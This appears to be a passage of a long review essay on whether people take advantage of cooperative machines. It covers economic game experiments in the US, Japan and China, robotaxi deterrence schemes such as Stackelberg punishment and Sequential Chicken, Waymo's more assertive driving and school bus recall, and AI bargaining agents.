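First players who kept all four stars reported much less guilt if they had taken them from the AI than from a human. *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already reported a similar difference among Americans playing the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average guilt after exploiting a cooperative partner was 0.7 if the partner was an AI and 1.5 if it was a human.

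These ratings may understate how differently people feel about human and AI partners. Only a quarter of second players in the Trust game exploited a human, and they were probably the people least troubled by it. Two-thirds exploited the AI, including many who might have felt too guilty to do the same to a person.

Low guilt could make exploitation easier, but the ratings can't establish this because participants gave them after seeing the outcome. Someone who has already taken the money has a reason to decide it was fine. Researchers could learn more by asking people how guilty they expect to feel before they choose, then checking whether the answers predict their choices.

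### The comparison with Japan

If Americans exploit machines because they feel little guilt about it, people who feel more guilt should exploit them less. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier.

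| | United States: with a human | United States: with an AI | Japan: with a human | Japan: with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In the Trust game, the gap was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan. The difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = 0.006) and remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory or economics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players treated the two kinds of partner almost identically, but the difference between the countries was not significant.

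The results support the claim that people in Japan exploited the AI less, at least in the Trust game, but can't establish that they treated it the same as a person. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in describing algorithm exploitation as "absent in Japan". The researchers combined the second players in the Trust game with those who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this group, 69 per cent of the Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 61 per cent with an AI. The difference could be random, but the researchers calculate that a study of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

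The two groups also played at different times and on different platforms. The Americans played on Amazon Mechanical Turk between February and May 2019, and the Japanese participants played on Yahoo! Crowdsourcing between June and August 2021, during the pandemic. The timing probably can't explain the whole difference in exploitation, since Americans still exploited the AI in the Trust and Reciprocity games in 2020.

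The choice of platform is harder to dismiss, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to favour one another, according to research that Karpus and colleagues cite in the 2021 paper. Americans paired with "another participant" may have been unusually generous to a fellow worker, which would exaggerate the gap between how they treated humans and AI. However, most of the difference between the United States and Japan comes from how people treated the AI. Americans shared with a human partner 9 percentage points more often than Japanese participants did, and shared with the AI 22 points less often.

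The guilt ratings fit the same pattern. Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for the Americans. The Japanese participants felt about as guilty after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a human. They also reported more anger and disappointment than the Americans after exploiting a human, so part of the difference may be a more general reaction to taking advantage of someone. The evidence that the countries differed especially in their guilt towards AI weakened once the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics (p = 0.072).

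Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants might feel worse because they are more willing to believe that machines have feelings, more worried about their reputation or more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the machine's earnings. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, but the last one would mean that guilt depends on who people think loses.

If people behave on the road much as they did in the games, Karpus and colleagues expect automated taxis to become established in Tokyo before New York. However, Waymo's growth in other American cities suggests that exploitation alone wouldn't keep automated taxis out of New York.

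### Who gets the machine's money?

The instructions in the main 2021 experiments didn't mention what would happen to the AI's earnings. This omission is common. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) checked the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 gave no information about the machine's payoff and only nine paid it to a person.

To test how much this matters, they then asked 899 Americans to make 30 decisions each about how to divide money between themselves and another player. Some participants chose without any previous move, while others responded to a move that had helped or hurt them. The table shows how often participants chose the more generous of two options.

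| Other player | Who received the other player's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Not stated | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine "kept" it | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

When the instructions didn't mention who would benefit, people were about half as generous to a machine as to a person. Telling them that another participant would get the money closed nearly two-thirds of that gap. The remaining gap of about six points is still evidence of a machine penalty, because a real person lost money whenever participants chose the selfish option. But the penalty is much smaller than it appears when people aren't told who benefits.

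It made no significant difference whether the money went to the programmer or to an uninvolved participant, so people don't seem to have been rewarding whoever built the machine. But the uninvolved participant was another worker on the same platform, whom people may have treated better than they would treat a stranger or a taxi company.

The researchers also estimated how much people care about another player's earnings when they themselves are ahead. In their measure, a person gives weight *s* to the other player's money and 1 − *s* to her own. The average *s* was 0.35 for a human partner, about 0.25 for a machine that earned money for a person, and close to zero for a machine that earned money for nobody. At 0.35, a person who was ahead would give up about 53p to raise the other player's earnings by £1.

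In the Trust game, keeping everything is worth 100(1 − *s*) to the second player and sharing is worth 70, so she should share if *s* is above 0.3. With these weights, she would share with a human but not with either machine.

That calculation leaves out gratitude. After a kind move, participants gave a human's earnings about 0.13 more weight, and von Schenk and colleagues found no difference in this increase when a machine was earning for a person. If the increase is roughly the same size, the total weight for that machine rises to about 0.38, and the second player should share with it too. A machine that earned money for nobody got no increase. The averages come from different games, so this is only a rough prediction, but it suggests the large gap in the Trust game might shrink a lot if participants knew that a person would get the AI's money.

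Other evidence is less encouraging. Americans in the 2020 Trust games still exploited an AI that represented an institution, although an institution may seem less deserving than a person. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026, published by PsyPost) describes experiments with over 3,000 people and five two-player games for real money, in which AI could make decisions on a player's behalf. The human partners showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew AI was involved, but behaved normally when they weren't sure.

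A real beneficiary therefore doesn't always remove the machine penalty. But reduced trust is a different problem from reduced fairness, because a partner who refuses to risk money on an AI's decision may be protecting himself, while one who keeps an unfair share is taking something from the beneficiary.

People may also choose to believe that nobody loses. Von Schenk and colleagues asked participants who had not been told where the machine's money went to say where they thought it went. Of those who had just played, 42 per cent thought nobody received it, compared with 18 per cent of a separate group who had only read the instructions. The players had a reason to prefer this answer, because it implied that their selfish choices harmed nobody.

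Drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi could use the same excuse by assuming that it is empty. They are sometimes right, but darkened windows or a quick glance can make the assumption easy to believe when it is wrong. A visible passenger, or a sign saying that someone is inside, might therefore discourage cutting in more than a friendlier-looking car would. The money games don't test this directly.

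### Is it wrong to take more from a machine?

Taking all the points in the Trust game may be sensible if nobody receives the AI's earnings. The researchers pay the second player $1.40 if she shares and $2 if she keeps everything, and they pay the AI nothing either way. The only loss from keeping everything is the extra 60 cents from the research budget. With a human partner, the two players earn $2.80 in total if she shares but only $2 if she keeps everything, so the selfish choice leaves them worse off overall.

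The 34 per cent of American and 56 per cent of Japanese participants who shared with the AI may have treated it like a person out of habit, or suspected that somebody would receive its money. Some may have thought that fair players should share regardless of who is on the other side. People could have shared for any of these reasons without believing that the AI wanted money. In an earlier survey that von Schenk and colleagues describe, people rated their agreement that machines need or desire money at 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans.

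Karpus and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that exploiting a cooperative AI that can't feel anything may be rational. They also suggest that people might feel no obligation to return its cooperation because they think it hasn't sacrificed anything. A person who cooperates gives up a chance to do better for himself, but people may think that a machine only does what its programmers or its training made it do.

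That may be a good reason not to feel grateful to a machine, but it doesn't justify taking money or time from the people it serves. Those people lose whether or not the machine cares, and they may also have given up something by choosing an honest or considerate agent. The defence is even weaker for people who don't know whether anyone will lose and avoid thinking about it.

The word "exploitation" can therefore make the 2021 results sound worse than they are. The experiments show that many Americans will take more from an AI when nobody has told them that this will hurt anyone. The six-point gap in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than the 41-point gap in the Trust game of whether they would do so at a known person's expense.

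Exploiting machines may also cause harm later, even when nobody loses at the time. Karpus and colleagues warn in both papers that habits formed with machines could affect how people treat each other, for instance if they can't tell whether an online partner is human. The experiments don't test this, because each person played only once and knew what kind of partner they had.

### What a single cheap game leaves out

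The second player in the Trust game gained 60 cents by exploiting her partner. Stakes this small may be realistic for a pedestrian who saves ten seconds, but they are a poor model of selling a flat. Larger sums would make it more tempting to exploit both people and machines, so it isn't clear whether the gap in how much people exploit each would grow or shrink.

The games also involve no physical danger, which is one reason their results can differ so much from those on the road. In the Delft driving simulator, labelling cars as automated made little difference when they drove like human-driven cars. In the Trust game, the label alone cut sharing by more than half. Drivers have to judge speed and distance however a car is labelled, whereas the second player in the Trust game faces no risk and only has to decide how much the other side's earnings matter.

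Single encounters also give people no reason to protect a relationship. The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty persists with practice. Karpus and colleagues note earlier research in which algorithms drew people into cooperation over repeated games, but only while the people thought they were playing a human, which might suggest that the penalty persists. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which people faced algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. How much people cooperated depended on the kind of opponent and its strategy. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found that when people could also chat with an AI, cooperation was high and at first comparable to that between humans.

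Results may also differ in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people saw only anonymous group results, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but whether the partner was labelled human or AI did not. A driver in traffic may similarly follow what other drivers do rather than consider whether each car is automated.

The AI in the 2021 experiments copied human players, so the games compare a fairly cooperative machine with a fairly cooperative person. They don't show how people treat a machine that is certain to concede. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a simulation in which a population of adapting players became less cooperative when they perceived the machines around them as sufficiently cooperative. The simulation can't prove that people would do the same, but it shows how a population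 could learn to take advantage of generous machines.

In the one-shot games, people played the AI only once, and it couldn't refuse to deal with them later, warn other machines or punish them for exploiting it. Any of these responses would change what a selfish player stood to gain, even if that player felt no guilt.

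## Can a machine deter exploitation and stay safe?

A machine can't punish someone who exploits it once and never meets it again. If they do meet again, the machine can give way at first and delay the person when they next meet. This is an example of what game theorists call the folk theorem, which says that players who meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperating by threatening to punish anyone who stops. A self-driving car can't use the harshest punishments, such as ramming the other driver, so it needs a mild one that still outweighs what the driver gained by exploiting it.

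### Punishment in the next round

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, a team at Brown University worked out how a car could punish a driver safely and at the least cost to itself. The car sets a cap, *θ*, on what the driver can earn in the next encounter. It then chooses whichever way of driving earns the car most while keeping the driver at or below the cap, on the assumption that he will make the best of it. If *a* is the car's policy, *M*(*a*) the driver's best response to it, and *C* and *D* the average rewards of the car and the driver, the car's problem is to

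maximise *C*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) subject to *D*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) ≤ *θ*.

The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it. With no cap, the car's best policy in the team's game was to become the bully and always go first. A car whose only objective was to hurt the driver would have blocked him indefinitely.

The team tested the idea on 55 Americans in an online game. Each person drove across a one-lane bridge 20 times while a self-driving car came the other way. Whoever started nearer the bridge had the right of way, and each crossing paid 13 cents minus one cent for every two seconds it took. For 18 participants, the car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if they drove onto it out of turn. For the other 37, the car also backed off, but it punished them in the next round by taking the bridge first and creeping across, which held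 them up for 18 seconds and left them with no more than 2 cents for that crossing. If they then respected the right of way, the car went back to normal.

| | Always cautious | Punished bullying in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Never bullied the car | 2 | 6 |
| Bullied it once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied it more than once | 16 | 17 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
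| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

Everyone who bullied the always-cautious car did it again, while almost half of those who bullied the punishing car stopped after one punishment (p = 0.0016). Most of the rest stopped within a few rounds. One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round". Most people facing the cautious car didn't think their own driving was fair, but that hadn't stopped them. The fairness figures are less reliable than the counts of bullying, because 32 and 91 per cent aren't possible shares of 18 people and may cover a different number of participants.

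The team estimates that crossing out of turn was worth about 2 cents to a driver and that a punished round cost 8 to 10, so the threat should work on anyone who thinks the car will recognise him more than about one time in four. The car always recognised the driver in the game, but a fleet in a city would have to identify drivers by their number plates, or pedestrians by their faces, and share the records among thousands of cars. Camara and Fox point out that European privacy law requires consent for processing data on individuals. Guessing how somebody will behave from their age or clothing instead could breach equality law.

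When the car crosses the bridge slowly to punish a driver, its own passengers lose about as much time as he does, although they may not have been in the car when he forced it to give way. Anyone queuing behind them waits too. The benefit goes to later passengers, whom the driver lets through because he has learned that the car punishes bullying, so a taxi company might struggle to justify the delay to a customer who is late for a train.

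The rule also punishes honest mistakes. A driver who misjudged whose turn it was gets the same 18-second penalty as one who didn't care. And the rule depends on a bottleneck, here a bridge that drivers need to cross. A pedestrian can walk round a car that stops in his way to punish him for something he did yesterday.

### A small chance of not yielding

To deter a stranger it will never meet again, a car has to impose the penalty on the spot. In the earlier example, a car that failed to yield once in a million times would be just dangerous enough to keep a pedestrian on the kerb. Sequential Chicken, a model that Charles Fox and colleagues first published in 2018, turns this idea into a driving rule.

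Camara and Fox model a pedestrian and a car approaching the same spot at right angles. The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. The pedestrian is *x* squares from the spot and the car is *y* squares away. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Both lose time on every turn, and both suffer a much larger loss if they reach the spot together.

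Let *v*(*y*, *x*) be the rewards the two players can expect from a given position if both play as well as possible. Each turn is then a small game of chicken, and its four outcomes are the positions where the next turn starts.

| | Pedestrian goes slow | Pedestrian goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes slow | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| Car goes fast | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

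A computer solves the model backwards. It starts with the final positions, whose values are known because somebody has either got across or been in a collision, then works out the best choices one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. If one side is clearly nearer, that side goes first. If they would arrive together, both choose at random, and the chance that each slows down rises as they get closer. Once one has slowed and the other hasn't, the tie is broken and the rest of the crossing is safe. Nearly every contest ends this way well before the collision point, but a small chance always remains that neither side gives way.

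A collision hurts a pedestrian more than it hurts a car, so in the model the stronger side gets its way more often. Camara and Fox attribute this to the weaker side yielding more, but Soni and Fox write that the stronger side yields less while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same. Either way, drivers have a reason to buy heavier vehicles, and other drivers then have a reason to copy them. Camara and Fox suggest taxing such vehicles to discourage this.

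The threat is real only if the car sometimes carries it out. Suppose a pedestrian had stepped out in front of the car on each of Waymo's 15 million trips in 2025. If the cars had failed to yield once in a million times, they would have hit about 15 people. Fewer people would step out once they knew of the risk, but the cars would still hit some of those who did. Camara and Fox themselves call programming a car to do this unethical. They add that a resulting death might legally count as premeditated murder, because somebody chose the odds in advance.

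A car that randomly didn't brake, as a deterrent, could also hurt people who weren't exploiting it. In January 2026, a child ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo, which caused minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A child who runs out without looking can't be deterred, but random failures to brake would endanger her as much as they would someone exploiting the car. To exempt children, the car would have to distinguish, in a fraction of a second, between people taking advantage of it and people who had made a mistake.

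### Discomfort instead of injury

Camara and Fox instead propose replacing a rare, terrible penalty with a frequent, mild one, the discomfort of having a car come too close. The mathematics works the same way. They use the zones of space around a person that Edward Hall proposed in the 1960s: an intimate zone up to 0.45 metres, a personal zone up to 1.2 metres and a social zone up to 3.6 metres. If somebody steps in front of a vehicle and it enters their personal zone, they have received a small penalty even if the vehicle then stops.

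In their account, the discomfort arises at distances where a car can still stop but a person can't get out of its way, so the person has to trust the car to stop. They find that for a vehicle moving at walking pace, this range closely matches Hall's social zone. But if the discomfort comes from having to trust the machine, it may fade as people learn that the machine can be trusted.

Soni and Fox's experiment was the first to try Sequential Chicken on a real vehicle with human subjects. To match the very slow vehicle, the 27 volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual walking speed. The vehicle yielded by halving its speed, not by stopping. Its software used a model in which a collision was as bad for each side as losing 100 seconds.

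The researchers recorded 572 moments at which the walker and the vehicle were on course to collide, and the walker won 57 per cent of these contests. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after each win by the walker and further away after each loss, which would have pushed the result towards an even split whatever strategy the vehicle used. The 57 per cent therefore can't be read as a natural success rate.

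The pattern of yielding is more informative. Hardly anyone had given way at four metres from the collision point, but almost everyone who hadn't already passed had given way by the end. The rise in between closely followed the model. The model predicts that people will slow down only about half the time within the last metre, but nearly all of them did.

The figure used earlier, which treats a collision as equivalent to losing three seconds, comes from this fit. Camara and Fox report a similar figure from a laboratory game in which two people walked towards each other. In virtual reality, where the simulated car could hit them, participants behaved as if they would give up almost unlimited time to avoid a collision. Three seconds therefore seems closer to what people would give up to avoid an awkward near miss than to avoid being run over. It may also reflect trust in the operator, who made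 three emergency stops, all when walkers were testing that safeguard.

The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't show that the strategy deterred anyone. It also relied on the operator for safety. Standard robot software stops for any obstacle, so the researchers hid pedestrians from that part of the system and had the operator hold down a handle that cut the power when released. A robot on a public pavement would need another safeguard, and once people knew it worked, they could rely on it as the three walkers relied on the operator.

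A machine can safely come uncomfortably close to people only at low speed. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second takes six seconds to cross the 1.2 metres of a person's personal zone, which leaves plenty of time to stop. A car at 40 km/h covers the same distance in about a tenth of a second and needs at least nine metres to brake. This remedy is therefore an option for a delivery robot or a car moving slowly through a crowd, but not for a car in moving traffic.

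Mild penalties also have to be frequent. If the penalty is equivalent to losing only three seconds, the vehicle would have to keep going more than three-quarters of the time to deter the pedestrian in the earlier example. People with every right to be there would feel crowded too, and the discomfort may be much worse for someone who is frail or can't see well.

Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether the law allows deliberately imposing even small harms on the public. The closest precedent they found is Facebook's experiment of showing some users sadder posts without asking them, which drew wide criticism. The Law Commissions in Britain, which advise on law reform, asked in a consultation whether automated vehicles should ever "edge through" pedestrians. Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate* reports that this and similar questions provoked a heated response.

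### Disguise, horns, fines and fences

An operator can keep the car cautious but make it harder to recognise as automated, as Volvo planned to do in its pilot programme. The driving simulator study in Delft partly supports this, since drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of cautious automated cars when they could tell the cars were automated.

Disguise works only because some human drivers are dangerous, so it protects less as automated cars replace them. It also hides information that other people have good reasons to know. For example, a police officer directing traffic needs to know whether anyone in the car can follow a hand signal. Robotaxis are also hard to disguise because the driver's seat is empty and, in Waymo's case, cameras and sensors stick out of the roof.

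A horn can embarrass people without endangering them. In the bridge game, the car honked while a driver was bullying it and throughout each punished round. The team found that without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. The horn is therefore useful alongside punishment, but the team didn't test it alone. Participants' comments suggest that the lost money mattered more than the horn.

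Honking mostly disturbs bystanders. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes Santa Monica residents who complained about Waymos beeping and humming at all hours as they pulled into charging stations. Waymo and the city are now suing each other. That noise wasn't meant to deter anyone, but a fleet that honked at every pedestrian who stepped into the road would spread similar noise along every busy street.

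Fines are more precise because a city can set the amount, and they don't require injuring or honking at anyone. Camara and Fox mention reports that Shenzhen has shown jaywalkers' pictures on public screens and tried using face recognition to send them fines. Hubei province, also in China, has reportedly sprayed jaywalkers with water. Fining about one person in 1,000 was enough in the earlier example, but doing so may require watching all 1,000. California lawmakers would also have to restore penalties for jaywalking, mostly to benefit taxi companies and their passengers.

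Cameras do little to deter people who don't expect consequences. School buses in Austin carry cameras, and the school district reports drivers to the police if they illegally pass a stopped bus. Yet on 12 January 2026, a Waymo and five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The five drivers may not have known about the cameras or may have thought a ticket unlikely. A robotaxi's cameras should worry pedestrians even less, since the company rarely has anything to gain by pursuing them.

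A consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission discussed tampering with driverless cars' sensors. A law against tampering would cover someone who throws a jacket over a car's cameras, but not someone who steps in front of the car without touching its equipment. Legislators could make it an offence to obstruct a driverless car on purpose, but the police would then have to show that a person in the road meant to stop the car and wasn't simply crossing.

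Fences between the pavement and the road, which Millard-Ball included in one of his three scenarios, work regardless of anyone's intentions, but they also delay people who never meant to exploit a car. Suppose 1,000 people a day cross a street, and 50 of them each make a driverless car wait for five seconds. The passengers lose about four minutes a day in total, or somewhat more if several people share a car. A fence that adds two minutes to everybody's walk would delay the pedestrians by a total of about 33 hours a day.

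Extra crossings with traffic lights could do better, because people would gain less by stepping into traffic. If a nearby light cut the time saved from ten seconds to two, the police in the earlier example would need to ticket only about one person in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000. The city pays for the lights, and cars stop more often, but they stop at predictable places, and pedestrians can cross without stepping in front of moving cars.

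### Driving more assertively

Waymo has made its cars drive more aggressively, a remedy that doesn't involve penalties. Bindley recalls that the cars used to wait for the other driver whenever two vehicles reached a stop sign together. In 2025, she saw one at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then change lanes without signalling. A driver described two of the cars weaving through a San Francisco tunnel like New York taxis. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) adds that the cars hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake sooner.

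electrive also reports that Waymo had confirmed the observations in Bindley's article, which included illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs. The article itself supports only part of this. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, confirmed that it had been making the cars more assertive but wouldn't discuss individual incidents. Waymo also said that its cars are designed to stop fully at stop signs.

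Ludwick explained why the cars had to become less passive with the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line but also forbids obstructing traffic. Most human drivers would go around the truck, so Waymos now do too. One regular passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because she had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She told Bindley that they now get around as well as an Uber driver. Blocking a lane with a parked truck isn't exploiting the car, so these are reasons to keep a car from getting stuck whether or not people are taking advantage of it.

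The Delft simulator study and the comparison of Waymo's and Lyft's cars at stop signs both suggest that assertive driving may still reduce exploitation. A car that takes its turn promptly gives other drivers less chance to go first. This doesn't require letting a collision happen, because the car can still brake if another driver goes anyway.

Pedestrians who step out can still count on the car to brake, which limits how much the change can deter them. SFist notes that Waymos remain very cautious near crosswalks when anyone is close by. The new style probably deters drivers who go out of turn at stop signs more than it deters pedestrians.

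More assertive driving also leaves some law-abiding pedestrians worse off. The man who told Bindley about a Waymo accelerating just behind him in a crosswalk wasn't taking advantage of the car, and he preferred Waymos when they strictly obeyed traffic laws. The company faced less risk for bending those laws than a human driver would. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only speak to a remote operator, because California law didn't yet allow them to cite a car without a driver, though the state was about to change that.

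The most serious trouble since then has involved school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, explains that the company had programmed its cars not to get in the way of buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

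The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. But the Austin school district recorded one case in which a Waymo moved while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

The recall report doesn't mention assertive driving, so it isn't evidence that the new style caused the violations. But it shows how a rule against holding others up can override a rule to stay put. Any attempt to make a cautious car less of an obstacle has to balance the same two rules, and a small error in predicting what a bus would do was enough to get the balance wrong.

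Waymo updated the software in November 2025, but the violations continued. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine, and both school districts had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, Blad reports. The regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it was examining had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

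At least one of the later violations came from a human mistake. Land Line reports that the Waymo that passed a bus in Austin on 12 January had first stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no. Using remote staff to get cautious cars moving again therefore adds a new source of error.

Waymo's overall safety record shows no sign that assertive driving has made its cars much more dangerous. When Bindley wrote, the company reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Waymo has since estimated that its cars prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million miles up to June 2026. About 170 million of those miles came after July 2025, so the estimate includes a lot of driving in the newer style. But it is a single total, and it comes from the company.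 To measure how the change affected safety, researchers would need injury rates and near misses from before and after it, on the same streets, with pedestrians counted separately.

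## Do people take advantage of AI agents that bargain, trade and serve?

An AI agent that sells, buys or handles complaints can concede money, better terms or hours of work, whereas a robotaxi can concede only a few seconds and a stretch of road. A customer who hears "no" from such an agent can also ask again. These agents are already in use. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions chatbots that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, a haggling bot at the clothing retailer ASOS and a bargaining agent on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. There seems to be no public count of how often people take advantage of these agents, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

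### Fair, selfish and cooperative agents

The machines in the one-shot money games were silent, but in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), the two sides talked first. In the study, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner in each round. The partners exchanged four short messages, then chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other got 10. A player who took advantage of a cooperative partner therefore gained 10 points, worth 0.6 yuan, while the partner lost 60.

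Some students played with other students and the rest with agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Each agent had one of three personas. The cooperative agent was meant to care about both players' points, and the selfish agent only about its own. The fair agent was meant to care about fairness but put its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's. None of them had instructions about when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise.

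Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The table shows their results.

| Partner | Encounters that led to an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the agent broke | Students' cooperation rate, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower (not significant) |
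| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower |

A rough measure of overall cooperation is the share of encounters that led to an agreement multiplied by the share of agreements that students kept. By this measure, students made and kept an agreement in about 41 per cent of encounters with humans, 38 per cent with fair agents, 26 per cent with cooperative agents and 17 per cent with selfish ones. The fair agents did about as well as humans, but that is a modest standard, since students broke nearly half of their agreements with each other.

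The cooperative agent is the closest of the three to a machine that always yields. It never broke an agreement, but students broke more than two-thirds of their agreements with it. Distrust can't explain this, because students rated the cooperative agent's trustworthiness at 2.4 on average on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair agent and −0.6 for human partners. They saw their partner's choice after every round, so they could learn that these machines always cooperated. They also thought the cooperative agent was less intelligent than the fair one.

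Wang and colleagues explain the fair agent's success by strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning judged that when these agents broke agreements, it was mostly for fear of being let down or ending up with less than their partner. The researchers think this resemblance to human behaviour made cooperation seem normal. Students were offered a bonus for accurately guessing how often other participants had cooperated, and those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates. Students who had played with cooperative agents were split over whether others would return the agents' generosity or exploit it.

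Students met a new partner each time, so defecting still earned more in every round, even with the fair agents. If the fair agents changed how students behaved, they must have done so by changing what students thought was normal or deserved.

But the comparison has a serious weakness. Among students who knew what their partners were, those who played with fair agents were all in Xi'an and the other three groups were all in Kunming. About 68 per cent of the students who played with fair agents were women, compared with 48 per cent of those who played with humans. Differences between the student groups could account for some of the fair agents' advantage.

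That advantage was also much smaller among the other half of the students, who were told only that their partners might be humans or machines. They cooperated with fair agents 4.1 percentage points more often than with cooperative ones, and the difference wasn't significant. Wang and colleagues say their key results didn't change in this setting, but that claim is too strong for the comparison between fair and cooperative agents.

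The experiment doesn't show that an agent should break promises, either. The fair agents also reached more agreements than the others, and the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking on its own. An agent that has to be honest could say that it will cooperate only if it expects its partner to do the same, but nobody in this experiment met such an agent.

### The cost of an AI label

Wang's agents differed in what they said and did. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) removed that difference in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* by using no AI. They told people in the United States that some players in their groups were AI, but humans made every decision. The analysis covered 2,234 participants.

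Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, whether or not the third accepted. Each point was worth 25.5p at the start and steadily lost value, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly. The same three people played ten rounds together. They could see whether the others were labelled human or AI, but they didn't know their own label. These were the results in groups that included both labels:

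| | Player labelled human | Player labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | 99.6p | 87.3p |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than players labelled human. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of the gap to worse terms and the rest to being left out of deals more often. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The earnings gap didn't clearly shrink or grow over the ten rounds.

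Saying that the AI might be acting for a person also made little difference. The gap was 16.0p in groups told that the AI players were independent and 14.8p in groups told that players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The experiment couldn't quite rule out a small benefit from the second description. This result is less hopeful than that of von Schenk and colleagues, whose participants became much more generous to a machine once they knew that a person would get its money. One possible reason is that von Schenk's instructions named the person who would be paid, whereas saying that somebody may have delegated a decision puts less emphasis on who loses.

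The lower earnings don't by themselves show that people exploited the AI players. Someone might offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less, which would be exploitation, or because they think it deserves less or would rather deal with a human. Godazgar and colleagues had preregistered a more direct test. If people exploit AI partners, they should keep more points in a two-player deal with an AI than in one with a human.

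There was no clear support for exploitation in the test. Players who faced one opponent of each kind kept 5.37 points in deals with the AI and 5.26 in deals with the human. In the main statistical model, the difference was 0.18 points (p = 0.089). It would be significant in a one-tailed test, which the team had also registered (p = 0.044), but the difference in the money players took home would not be (p = 0.076). The comparison also leaves out offers that never became deals.

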